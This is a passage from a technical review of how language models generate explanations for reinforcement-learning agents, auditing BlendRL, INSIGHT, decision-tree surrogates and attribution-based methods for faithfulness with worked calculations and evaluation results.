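The second effect is tiny. Suppose the diver is directly below and visible, the oxygen is fine, and the logic policy applies a softmax to the scores of its six printed rules. With an empty submarine, "the divers are full" still has a truth value of 0.54, so the rule for surfacing applies at about half strength and the rule for moving down gets a probability of 19.6 per cent. With six divers, the truth value is 1 and the probability of the rule for moving down is 19.2 per cent. If the printed rules are correct, the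 logic policy is almost as likely to move down for a diver when the submarine is full as when it is empty. The explainer's "since the divers have not been fully collected yet" suggests a much stronger dependence.

### What the prompt leaves out

Several quantities that determined the move, or would help to interpret it, are missing from all three prompts:

- **The blending weight β**, and so the shares of the network and the rules in the decision.
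- **The weights of the rules and the truth values of the facts.** "Player is on left of ladder1" reads the same whether its truth value is 0.95 or 0.55.
- **The attributions**, both for the facts and for the pixels.
- **The rejected actions and all the probabilities.** Of the 18 joystick inputs that the Farama Foundation lists for Seaquest, six have a downward component, including "down" combined with "fire". The prompt contains only the one that the agent took.

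Most of this would take no extra computation, because BlendRL already has to compute β and the action probabilities of both policies at every step to choose an action. The attributions take some extra computation, but Shindo and colleagues already produce them for their figures.

The effect of leaving out β is easiest to see when both policies favour the same action. Suppose the kangaroo is to the left of ladder1, the neural network gives "right" a probability of 0.8, and the logic policy gives it 0.7. (Both numbers are invented, and 0.7 is more than the printed Kangaroo weights would allow, but the argument does not depend on this.) The overall probability is β × 0.8 + (1 − β) × 0.7:

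| β | Contribution of the network | Contribution of the rules | Overall probability of "right" | Share due to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 89% |

The prompt is identical in all three cases, even though the ladder explains the move well only when β is 0.1. Adding the overall probability to the prompt would hardly help, because that probability varies only from 0.71 to 0.79.

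A better language model can't solve this problem, because it can't recover information that its prompt neither contains nor implies. Suppose this prompt arises 100 times, and the rules account for most of the probability in 60 cases and the network in the other 40. An explainer that always names the ladder rule is right 60 times. No explainer that must name one of the two can do better on average, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the 60 cases from the 40. An explainer could instead write that the ladder is only one possible reason, which would be more honest but wouldn't tell the user what drove this move.

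Given a screenshot, a capable model could notice a monkey beside the kangaroo. If the prompt also included the blending rules, the model could infer that the network was probably in control. Without those rules, it would have no reason to connect the monkey with a change of control.

### When the neural network is in control

Shindo and colleagues found that the logic attributions can miss a monkey next to the player when the network is in control, while the network's heat map, though noisy, picks out relevant objects. They conclude that the two policies complement each other, which is fair if the user sees both attributions. But the explainer receives only what they call BlendRL's logic explanation.

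They write that the logic policy "may miss" such an object, but judging by the printed rules, it must. The action rules for Kangaroo refer to ladders and floors but not to monkeys, so changing the truth value of "a monkey is close by" does not change the logic policy's probabilities, and the gradient is exactly zero even if the monkey is touching the kangaroo. The same is true of sharks and missiles in Seaquest and barrels in Donkey Kong, which appear only in the blending rules. A prompt with facts from the action rules alone would therefore never include a fact about an enemy.

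Shindo and colleagues saw control pass back and forth between the two policies over 1,000 steps of play in both games, so these states are not rare. In Seaquest, the network's share of control also grew during training, because a better agent survives long enough to reach parts of the game with more enemies. Explanations based on the rules would therefore cover less of the agent's behaviour as it improved.

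Shindo and colleagues counted which policy was responsible for which actions over 10,000 steps of Seaquest. In their summary, they attribute reactive moves such as firing mainly to the logic policy. They probably swapped the names of the two policies, because none of the logic policy's printed rules is about firing and the rest of the paper assigns shooting to the network.

### How much evidence the examples provide

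Shindo and colleagues say their experiments will show that BlendRL can generate "faithful explanations", and they conclude that the texts make the agent more transparent and give clearer insight into its choices. Their only evidence about the texts is the three examples. They do not report testing the texts with readers or measuring whether the texts match what the policy does.

Three examples would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample and all faithful. An explainer that is wrong 63 per cent of the time still gets three out of three right about once in twenty times (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These examples are also likely to be easier than average, because in each one the agent moves towards a ladder or a diver, which is what the rules are for. None involves punching a monkey, shooting a shark or jumping over a barrel.

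The examples show that a language model can turn terse facts into fluent text, which helps people who would not read logical notation. But the figure's short labels already state the relation to the ladder in ordinary English, without the extra claims in the audit above. A fixed template such as "It moved right because ladder1 was to its right on the same floor" would also be easy to read. The language model mainly adds the purpose of the move, which it takes from the task description.

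Later researchers have measured the quality of such texts. Belouadah and colleagues say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first empirical evaluation of language-model explanations for deep reinforcement-learning agents. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) compared how well several language models explain agents' failures, and examined how the results depend on the prompt's design and how it represents the game. Shindo and colleagues published only one prompt and one text per game, so readers can't tell from their results how much the wording or the model matters.

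### A prompt with the missing quantities

A fuller prompt for BlendRL could look like the sketch below. It uses the earlier example, in which a monkey approaches while the kangaroo is to the left of ladder1. The weight 0.74 is from the printed rules, and the other numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones.

In the game, the player can reach the joey by climbing ladders, and monkeys are dangerous. The agent was trained to collect points and may not be trying to reach the joey.

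A neural network computes one policy from the pixels, and weighted rules compute another from the facts. The agent draws its action from a weighted average of the two.

Blending weight: network 0.90, rules 0.10
Blending condition with the highest score: a monkey is close by

Action taken: right
Probability of "right": network 0.60, rules 0.47, overall 0.59
Share of this probability due to the rules: 8%
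Other actions, overall: fire 0.27, up 0.07, left 0.07

Rule for "right" (weight 0.74):
  player is left of ladder1 (truth value 0.90)
  player and ladder1 are on the same floor (0.95)

Network attribution by object:
  monkey 0.31, player 0.12, ladder1 0.02

Instruction: Explain the action in at most three sentences.
Start with the part of the agent that contributed most.
Present information about the game as background, not as the
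agent's reason. If the data do not identify a reason, write that.
```

An explainer could write from this: "The neural network was mainly responsible for the move to the right. A nearby monkey had the largest attribution, but the data do not show whether the agent was moving in to punch it. The ladder rule also favoured going right but supplied only 8 per cent of the probability." This is less satisfying than the published Kangaroo text, but every claim can be traced to a line in the prompt.

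The network's attributions are the weakest part of the sketch. A program would have to add up the attributions of each object's pixels to get one number per object. Positive and negative values can then cancel out, and the heat maps were noisy even when the network was in control. A high number for the monkey would also not show which of its properties mattered, such as its position or direction of movement.

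More numbers also give the explainer more to misread. It might overlook the 8 per cent and write about the ladder anyway, because that makes a more interesting explanation. A program could prevent this by calculating the rules' share first and passing on the ladder facts only if the share is above, say, 50 per cent. Shindo and colleagues mention a variant of BlendRL that would make this simpler. It gives the network full control when β is above 0.5 and the rules full control otherwise, so each action comes from one policy. The prompt could then name that policy instead of giving a percentage for the explainer to interpret.

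## Explanations built from a policy's equations and gradients

BlendRL's prompts contain a few facts and no description of how the agent turns them into a move. INSIGHT, the system that inspired these prompts, gives GPT-4 the formulas for the action probabilities, the positions of the objects and a gradient for each position. The INSIGHT paper, *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, includes the full prompt for one move in Pong, so readers can calculate what the policy did on that move and check the explanation against it.

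### From four frames to a set of equations

INSIGHT's perception network takes in the last four greyscale frames and predicts whether each object is present, how large it is and where it is, with positions scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It does not need the console's memory. To train the network, Luo and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames of each game while a trained neural agent played. They ran the frames through FastSAM, which divides an image into objects, and DeAot, which tracks objects from frame to frame. They then trained the network on the results.

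An *equation network* then turns the positions into a score for each action. It uses only constants, sums, products, squares and cubes, so a program can write out the calculation as a formula. The network can take two coordinates for each of 256 objects in four frames, or 2,048 inputs, and a formula that used them all would be very long. Training therefore adds a penalty of √|w| for each weight w, smoothed near zero. The penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but 2 for four weights of 0.25, so training favours a few large weights over many small ones. The Pong policy that Luo and colleagues printed uses only 14 of the 2,048 inputs.

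Errors in the object positions limit how accurate any explanation can be. In Pong, the average error for the objects that the policy uses is 0.013, or about 1 per cent of the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it is 0.148. An explanation that places a car "just ahead" of the chicken could therefore be badly wrong even if GPT-4 makes no mistakes of its own.

### Which actor GPT-4 explains

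INSIGHT trains two policies, which Luo and colleagues call actors. The *neural actor* works from the perception network's internal signals. It plays the game during training and learns from the reward. The *equation actor* works from the predicted positions and learns to imitate the neural actor by minimising this loss:

L = −E[log π_EQL(a|s)], with s and a drawn from the neural actor's play

Here π_EQL(a|s) is the probability that the equation actor gives action a in state s, and E is the average over the states and actions in the neural actor's games. The loss is high when the equation actor gives a low probability to an action the neural actor often takes. Suppose the neural actor gives "up" 0.8 and the other two actions 0.1 each, and the equation actor gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The loss for this state is −(0.8 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.2) ≈ 0.73. It would reach its minimum, 0.64,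 if the equation actor's probabilities matched the neural actor's.

Formulas over a few positions can't express every policy, so an equation actor that learned by trial and error might explore badly. Luo and colleagues therefore use two actors, so that the equation actor can copy a good player, which is easier. When they trained the equation actor directly on the reward instead, it did worse in three of the five games they compared.

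After training, INSIGHT's equation actor plays on its own, and GPT-4 explains that actor. The prompt contains the actor's formulas and states that this policy played the game from which the example comes. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* instead uses a decision tree as a surrogate to describe an opaque agent, which continues to play.

An explanation of the equation actor may not apply to the neural actor, because the loss compares only their action probabilities. If the neural actor follows the ball and the equation actor computes the same probabilities from the paddles, the loss is at its minimum, but an explanation of one actor is false of the other.

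Using readable equations barely lowered the agent's scores. The equation actor roughly matched or beat a purely neural agent in all nine Atari games that Luo and colleagues tried, and it averaged 20.9 in Pong, where the maximum is 21.

### From formulas to sentences

The first part of the prompt links the policy's variables to the game, a step that Luo and colleagues call concept grounding. It describes Pong, including which paddle belongs to the agent and how to earn a point. It then defines the coordinate system, in which height runs from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and the naming scheme. For example, "y_agent_4" is the height of the agent's paddle in frame 4, the current one, and "y_opponent_1" is the height of the opponent's paddle three frames earlier. Most of the information that links the variables to the game is already in these names. A person presumably supplied them, since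 FastSAM separates objects but does not label them.

Next come the formulas. There are six scores, two for each of the actions "up", "down" and "noop" (doing nothing). The probability of "up" is

P(up) = (e^up1 + e^up2) / (sum of e^score over all six scores)

The six formulas have just over a hundred terms between them. One contains −8.2·y_agent_4, for example, and another contains 0.6·y_opponent_1·y_opponent_2.

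When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 only such equations, it returned empty answers such as "the policy is complex, involving non-linear combinations of input variables", which is true of practically any policy the method could produce. They do not analyse why, but the formulas suggest a reason. In a product such as y_opponent_1·y_opponent_2, the effect of one position depends on the other. Raising an action's score also doesn't always make that action more likely, because the other scores may rise as well. Getting from a list of coefficients to "it goes up when..." therefore takes several calculations.

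Luo and colleagues therefore split the task of interpreting the whole policy into three steps. Taking one action at a time, GPT-4 first works out how each variable affects the scores, then works out how the scores affect the probabilities, and finally summarises the results. The prompt also contains rules, the most important of which is that GPT-4 may use its knowledge of Pong but must base its conclusions on the policy's mathematics. They report that in preliminary experiments the rules brought the explanations closer to the policy's behaviour, but give no figures.

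GPT-4's interpretation of the Pong policy was partly right. It correctly left out the ball because the ball's coefficients are small. It also wrote that "up" becomes less likely as the agent's paddle moves upwards, which Luo and colleagues found unconvincing because GPT-4 had followed the effect through one part of the formula but not another. The printed formulas suggest the opposite in many states, since −8.2·y_agent_4 makes "up" more likely when the paddle is high. However, these may not be quite the formulas the paper discusses, because its discussion mentions intermediate variables missing from the printed prompt and a coefficient of −0.13 for "noop" that is not in the printed "noop" formulas.

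To explain one decision, the prompt adds the action, the 16 positions of the ball and the paddles, and a gradient for each position. Four more rules require the explanation to be specific about why the agent preferred "up" to the other actions, easy to read, consistent with the coordinate system, and based entirely on the equations, positions and gradients.

This is a much better basis for an explanation than BlendRL's shorter prompt, but it has two weaknesses. The prompt leaves out the probabilities, so GPT-4 would have to evaluate a hundred terms to find out how strongly the policy favoured "up". It also gives whether the action would earn the agent a point as an example of what to explain, although the equations don't refer to points. This encourages GPT-4 to invent a purpose for the move, which the rule about using only the equations is supposed to prevent.

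### One move up in Pong

The prompt gives gradients of the *log-probability* of "up", the natural logarithm of its probability. If the gradient with respect to a position is 0.02, increasing that position by 0.01 multiplies the probability of "up" by about 1.0002.

| Object | Largest gradient | Position it belongs to | Sum over all its positions, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.0013 | Horizontal, current frame | 0.004 |
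| Opponent's paddle | 0.021 | Height, three steps earlier | 0.041 |
| Agent's own paddle | −0.049 | Height, current frame | 0.114 |

"Up" was about 16 times as sensitive to the opponent's paddle as to the ball, judged by the largest gradients. This difference appears in the GPT-4 text, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent is exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing. This is the most useful finding in the explanation, and it matches earlier findings on neural Pong agents.

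The formulas support the same conclusion for every state, which is better evidence of a habit than one state alone. The ball's positions never appear in a product and have coefficients of at most 0.15, so the ball can change any of the six scores by no more than about 0.45, which multiplies e^score by at most 1.6. The agent's own current height has a coefficient of −8.2 and can change one score by 8.2, which changes e^score by a factor of about 3,600.

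Such an agent can still win because the opponent is a fixed program that follows the ball, so the position of its paddle roughly indicates where the ball is. The strategy should fail when the paddle no longer follows the ball, and TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that neural Pong agents play worse against a lazier opponent.

GPT-4 could find this from the gradients alone, without expertise in Pong. A program that sorted them by size would have found it too. GPT-4 also picked out the relevant comparison and put it in words, which is useful to someone who would otherwise have to read 16 numbers in scientific notation.

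### The paddle that jumped

In the same prompt, the height of the agent's own paddle is 1.0 in the first three frames and 0.0 in the fourth. The paddle would have had to cross the whole screen in a single step, which is faster than any paddle in Pong can move.

GPT-4 described the motion of this paddle incorrectly. Luo and colleagues attribute this to possible fluctuations in the predicted positions, but the jump is more than 70 times the average error in Pong, too large for an ordinary fluctuation. An exact 0.0 could arise in at least two ways. INSIGHT clips predictions to the range from 0 to 1. It also masks the positions of objects that it classifies as absent, and the training data give a missing object the coordinates (0, 0). The 0.0 may therefore mean either that the paddle is at the top or that it was not found.

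The error affects more than one clause of the explanation, because the policy's choice depended on it. The printed formulas make it possible to calculate the probability of "up" for the recorded state and for altered versions of it:

| Positions | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 99.8% |
| Ball anywhere on the screen | 99.8% |
| Opponent's paddle at the top in all four frames, instead of the bottom | 95% |
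| Agent's own paddle at the bottom in the current frame, instead of the top | 20% |

If the perception network had placed the paddle at the bottom in all four frames, the agent would have had a 65 per cent probability of doing nothing ("noop"). So if the 0.0 is a mistake, the best explanation of the move is that the perception network misplaced the agent's paddle. The opponent's position mattered a little and the ball's did not matter at all.

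A reader would not learn this from the published text. According to the paper's first version, *INSIGHT* (2024), the text's conclusion included purposes such as intercepting or hitting the ball, and supported them with facts such as the opponent's motion. But the opponent's recorded height is 1.0 in all four frames, so the opponent did not move, and the ball had practically no influence on the choice. A person would be trying to hit the ball. The text correctly reported that the choice had a low sensitivity to the ball, but then gave the ball as a reason for it.

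Silently correcting the paddle's position would have made the explanation less faithful, as with a monkey missing from BlendRL's object table. The best text would explain that the agent's input placed its paddle at the top, that this made "up" almost certain, and that the position is probably wrong. A simple program could flag such cases before they reach GPT-4 by checking whether an object has moved faster than the game allows.

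Luo and colleagues originally described the two Pong texts in *INSIGHT* as "free of factual errors", although they acknowledged minor mistakes in the same paragraph. They removed the phrase from the final version but kept the mistakes.

### What a gradient shows about a cause

A gradient describes a causal relation inside the policy. Changing only the number for the paddle's height, by a tiny amount, would change the probability in line with the gradient. The BlendRL explainer has less information to work from. But readers can easily read too much into a gradient, and the Pong example shows several ways this can happen.

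*A gradient describes only small changes.* The largest gradient in the prompt is −0.049. If that slope stayed the same from 0 to 1, moving the paddle from top to bottom would lower the probability of "up" from 99.8 to about 95 per cent, but the formulas give 20 per cent. An explanation based on the gradient alone would rank the paddle first but greatly understate its effect.

*Gradients shrink when the agent is nearly certain.* A probability of 99.8 per cent can hardly rise, and small changes in the state barely lower it. With the paddle at the top, the printed formulas give a gradient of −0.015 for the paddle's height. With the paddle at the bottom, where "up" has a probability of 20 per cent, they give −6.0, about 400 times as much. Gradients can therefore be compared within one state, but a larger gradient in another state doesn't show that the object influenced the agent's choice more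 there.

*Sensitivity is different from contribution.* The paddle's current height, y_agent_4, has the largest gradient, but its value is 0 (the top position), so the term −8.2·y_agent_4 adds nothing to the score for "up". Whether the height "caused" the move depends on the comparison. The top position made all the difference compared with the bottom, but almost none compared with a position slightly lower down. Shapley values deal with this by dividing the difference between the actual output and a reference output among the inputs. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses an approximation of them, DeepSHAP, to answer users' questions about which inputs were important. Users need to know the reference to interpret the answers.

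*The inputs do not change one at a time in a real game.* The gradients for the agent's own paddle are 0.046 in frame 3 and −0.049 in frame 4, so they nearly cancel if the paddle is slightly lower in both frames. Together they mainly measure whether the paddle has just moved. Summing the gradients over all four frames gives −0.013 for the agent's paddle and 0.034 for the opponent's. By this measure, the opponent's position mattered more than the agent's, which reverses the ranking in the table of gradients.

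The ball's gradient may instead understate its influence, because it describes what happens when the ball moves and the opponent stays put. In a game, the opponent follows the ball, so the ball could have a large indirect effect on the agent through the opponent's paddle. Saying that the agent ignores the ball is therefore accurate as a description of the formulas but misleading as a description of a whole rally.

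The published gradients in this example also don't match the published formulas. For the current height of the agent's paddle, the formulas give −0.015 and the prompt gives −0.049. For its height three steps earlier, the formulas give nearly zero and the prompt gives −0.014. The prompt also lists small gradients for the ball in frame 2, which appears in none of the formulas. Perhaps Luo and colleagues calculated the gradients with the full network and then left small terms out of the formulas, or the numbers may come from different versions of the policy. Both sets of gradients rank the agent's paddle first, the opponent's second and the ball last, so the main finding still holds. But GPT-4 had instructions to base its answer entirely on these two inconsistent sources, and the probabilities calculated above hold only for the printed formulas.

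### Measuring the quality of the texts

Luo and colleagues trained agents for nine Atari games and tested their scores thoroughly, but the paper shows only two explanations, one of the policy and one of a single move, both for Pong. They did not measure how often such texts are correct and leave quantitative evaluation to future work. They still conclude that the texts are friendly to non-experts and reveal some patterns in the agent's decisions. The opponent's paddle is a good example of such a pattern. They report no user study, so the claim that the texts are friendly to non-experts is their own impression.

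Several groups have since measured explanations of other reinforcement-learning agents. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) comes closest to what is missing here. Its method extracts rules from a language model's explanations and assesses their correctness by how well they represent the recorded data and the task. This would detect an explanation that contradicts the agent's behaviour, but it might miss one that wrongly cites the ball, because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle will usually move as if it were following the ball.

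*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) introduces metrics for symbolic descriptions of a policy, to complement people's subjective judgements. The metrics are designed for logical rules, so they would need some adaptation for INSIGHT's formulas. Even if the formulas scored well, GPT-4 could still describe them incorrectly.

In other studies, people or language models judge the texts. In *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evaluators predicted an agent's decisions from its explanations. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75.5 per cent of participants preferred its language-model summaries of a policy to explanations that demonstrate the agent's behaviour. This doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, because people might well prefer a text about hitting the ball to one about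 a misread paddle even if the agent had misread the paddle.

INSIGHT's explanations should be unusually easy to check, because the policy is a formula that a program can evaluate in any state. To test the claim that "up" becomes less likely as the paddle rises, a program could draw 1,000 states from recorded games, raise the paddle a little in each, and count how often the probability of "up" falls. Testing a claim about a single move would require only one state and the alternatives to it, as in the table of probabilities for the jumping paddle. Turning GPT-4's sentences into claims precise enough to test is harder. For example, "The agent moved up to intercept the ball" has to become something like "with the ball elsewhere, the agent would have been less likely to move up", which is false for this move.

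## Explanations for agents whose policy cannot be read

BlendRL has rules and INSIGHT has formulas, but most trained agents are neural networks with neither. An explainer for such an agent needs another description of the policy. One option is to train a surrogate, such as a decision tree that imitates the agent, and explain how the tree arrives at the action. Another is to compute an attribution for each of the network's inputs and have the explainer put the numbers into words.

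### Training a tree to imitate the agent

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained such a tree on an agent's recorded games and gave GPT-4 the tests that led to a particular move. The same group developed the method further in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*.

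A tree trained only on the agent's own games plays badly after its first mistake, because it reaches states the agent would have avoided. The two later papers therefore use the DAgger algorithm. The tree plays, the program checks what the agent would do in the states the tree reached, and the program retrains the tree with these examples added to the data. The group describes the method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also requires access to the agent, since a recording doesn't show what the agent would do in new states.

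To explain a move, a program runs the current state through the tree and uses templates to write down each test along the way. The explainer receives this *path*, the action, a description of the game, a note on what the path means, and three examples with human-written explanations.

For Pac-Man, a state consists of 13 yes-or-no facts. The table below shows 12 of them for a published example. An asterisk marks the facts that the tree tested.

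| | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | no* | no | yes* | no* |
| Ghost within three cells | no | no* | no | no* |
| Nearest food | no* | yes* | no | no* |

The last fact is that the ghosts are frightened, which means that Pac-Man can eat them for points. The tree did not test this.

The program turns the eight tests into lines such as "There is food to the south" and adds that Pac-Man moved south. The example's explanation is that Pac-Man moved south because there was food and no ghost in that direction, making it a safe way to score.

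This explanation uses only two of the eight tests, and the path doesn't show whether those are the two that mattered. A test matters only if the opposite result would have led to a different action. For example, the tree may have tested for a wall to the west but would have chosen south either way. A program could find such tests by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the tree, but in this method the explainer has to guess which tests mattered.

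The person who wrote the example added safety and the wish to score as reasons. Safety is a doubtful reason here, because a frightened ghost to the south would have been worth eating. An explainer that saw only the path couldn't notice this, and the example encourages it to add purposes that are not in the tree.

### Does the tree path improve the explanations?

The 2025 experiments used Pac-Man, BabyAI, and a search-and-rescue game. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent has to reach a red ball. In the search-and-rescue game, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic rescues the victims.

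The agents in these experiments were hand-written programs, not trained networks, so the researchers knew the reason for each move and could compare it with the explanation. But a tree can probably imitate hand-written rules more easily than it can imitate a neural network, so the results may be better than they would be for a trained agent.

The researchers compared three prompts. One contained the tree path, one contained the current state and a sample of the agent's other states and actions, and one contained only the current state. GPT-4o then ranked the three resulting texts for each of 100 moves. The table shows how often each prompt produced the text that it ranked as most correct:

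| Explainer and game | Tree path | Sample of moves | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, search and rescue (rescue-first agents) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| GPT-4, BabyAI | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| GPT-4, Pac-Man | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Llama 2, Pac-Man | 57% | 17% | 26% |

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* concludes that the tree path ranked highest for every game and explainer, but GPT-4's correctness in Pac-Man is an exception. Perhaps GPT-4 could work out a simple agent's reason from the 13 facts, while the path left some of them out.

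A ranking doesn't show whether even the best text is right, so an expert also graded GPT-4's search-and-rescue texts by hand. Some agents rescued victims and cleared rubble as soon as they found them, some explored every room first, and some followed a fixed route and ignored everything. The table shows how often the text identified the correct strategy:

| Agent | Kind of state | Tree path | Sample of moves | State only |
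|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | Distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue first | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | Distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Explore first | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | Any | 80% | 5% | 0% |

In the ambiguous states, an agent that rescues first and one that explores first would make the same move. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain the move as an attempt to rescue someone, as the task description suggests. Its explanations were therefore often right for agents that rescue first and always wrong for agents that explore first. This is the best evidence for using a tree, because adding the path corrected the explanation in cases where knowledge of the game was misleading.

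The path was less useful for identifying which room the agent was heading for. When the explorer's goal was distant, 25 per cent of the texts named the correct room. When the goal was one step away, 70 per cent did so with the path, compared with 95 per cent with a sample of moves and 90 per cent with the state alone. Most of these percentages come from 20 texts each, so small differences mean little.

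The path also reduced invented facts and faulty assumptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, 0 to 15 per cent of the explanations based on the path contained such errors, depending on the agent and kind of state, compared with 12 to 60 per cent of those based on the state alone. For the agents on a fixed route, the rates were 5 per cent with the path, 30 per cent with the state alone, and 57 per cent with a sample of moves. The rate was lower with the state alone than with the sample apparently because GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had no examples to over-interpret.

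The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the agent's next move from the explanation that GPT-4 had written. For explorers in ambiguous states, its predictions were right 90 per cent of the time when it was given the path, 5 per cent with a sample of moves and 30 per cent with the state alone. For the fixed route, it was most accurate with the sample of moves, at 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent with the path. With the sample, GPT-4 identified that the agent moved north and south, but none of its predictions came with the right reason.

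### What readers made of the texts

In the 2025 user study, 29 participants, mostly students, predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They did significantly better with texts based on the tree path than with texts based on a sample of moves, a plain template that listed the tests, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1 times as high in the three comparisons, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison.

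The study found no significant difference between the path-based texts and explanations by a human expert, but it could easily have missed a real one. The comparison depended on 16 pairs of predictions in which one kind of text led to a correct answer and the other did not. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10-to-6 split among those pairs.

Participants liked the texts based on a sample of moves about as much as the path-based ones, although the path-based texts led to much better predictions. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that a text did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it at least as highly, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably spot invented facts.

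In a 2023 study with 40 participants and 1,106 answers, Zhang and colleagues found that people preferred the path-based texts to those based on a sample of moves, and did not prefer the expert's texts to the path-based ones. In the 2025 study, however, participants clearly preferred the expert's texts.

### When the tree disagrees with the agent

The standard measure of a surrogate's quality is how often it chooses the same action as the agent. *ReShap* (2026), which tests surrogates on the Atari game Road Runner and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, defines this as

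F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{π_surrogate(s) = π_agent(s)}

where S is a set of states, and the term after the sum sign is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. *ReShap* calls F a fidelity score, but it only compares actions, not the reasons for them.

By this measure, the trees in the 2025 experiments scored between 83 and 100 per cent in search and rescue, 77.9 per cent in Pac-Man and 75.0 per cent in BabyAI. The system produces no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions. This prevents the explainer from justifying a move the tree would not have made, but it leaves about a fifth of the agent's moves in Pac-Man unexplained. These probably include many unusual moves, which are often the ones a developer wants to understand.

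An explanation that passes the filter can still be wrong. In Pong, a tree might test the ball's position when the agent actually responds to the opponent's paddle. Because the ball and the paddle move together, this false explanation would usually pass the filter.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how common this is. Suppose the tree always agrees with the agent when the tree's reason is right, and sometimes agrees when it is wrong. If it agrees in 25 per cent of the cases where its reason is wrong, as with random guesses among four moves, an overall agreement rate of 77.9 per cent means that about 90 per cent of the explained moves have the right reason. If it agrees in 60 per cent of those cases, because it tests facts that usually occur alongside the ones the agent uses, the figure drops to 57 per cent.

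Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that the path contains rules the agent "may" have used. But their prompt also suggests that an important fact missing from the path may not have mattered to the agent. In a sample conversation, a user asks why the medic ignored a victim in a certain room. GPT-4's reply is that either the victim was missing from the medic's observation or the medic didn't consider it. The reply leaves out a third possibility, that the medic did consider the victim and the tree failed to capture this.

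*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* argues that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people manage with a rough idea of what their pets are thinking. But a decision tree that imitates an agent's normal play well may miss a rare reaction that causes a failure.

The tree also needs named features, such as "wall to the north", and can't use raw pixels. For an Atari agent, someone would first have to convert the screen into an object-centric state.

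### Explaining from raw records of play

A simpler approach is to leave out the tree and have the explainer look for patterns in a sample of the agent's moves. The weak results from this approach may be partly because older models accepted only short prompts. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues could fit only five state-action pairs into the prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts and would probably do better.

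More data may not be enough, however. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) tested whether language models can infer an agent's behaviour from its interaction history and found that they struggled to do so reliably.

More recent results look better but concern an easier question. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues collected 91 failures in Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 the final states and actions and asked them to explain what went wrong. Explanations from short prompts were rated higher than those from prompts with the game's full documentation.

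The researchers also removed all mentions of Lunar Lander from the prompt and reversed the order of the numbers describing the state. The ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the models don't seem to have relied on recognising the game. GPT-5 rated the texts, including its own, although one of the researchers reviewed the ratings.

A record of states and actions can show that a lander crashed because it was tilted too far when it touched the ground, but not why the policy fired the wrong engine three seconds earlier. Good explanations of failures are therefore only weak evidence that a language model can explain single actions from the same data.

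### Putting attributions into words

If the network is available, a program can compute how much each input contributed to the action. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) does this with integrated gradients, the method that BlendRL uses for pixels. The agents in the study played CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and Lunar Lander. Both games have short lists of named inputs. CartPole has four numbers, and Lunar Lander has eight, including the craft's position, speed and tilt.

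The prompt contains the state, the action, the attributions, the agent's goal, the effects of the engines, and common mistakes to avoid. It also includes an instruction to explain how the action helps the lander reach the pad and land safely. The instruction assumes that the action helps, so the explainer has to find a benefit even when the agent made a mistake.

The researchers compared three ways of producing the text:

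- **Chain-of-thought prompting:** The explainer reasons through the data step by step and writes one explanation.
- **Tree search:** The explainer writes a draft, a critic lists its faults, the explainer revises it, and an evaluator scores the result. The search then continues from the most promising version. With four rounds, this takes 16 calls to a language model per explanation. (This tree consists of drafts and has nothing to do with the decision trees above.)
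- **Fine-tuning:** The explainer trains on 500 examples per game, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote and the researchers checked.

They graded the texts by hand from 0 to 2 for *soundness*, which covers the game's mechanics and the agent's goal, and *fidelity*, which is about citing the inputs with the highest attributions. These are the average scores for Lunar Lander, with soundness first:

| Explainer | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuned |
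|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 / 1.51 | 1.90 / 1.87 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
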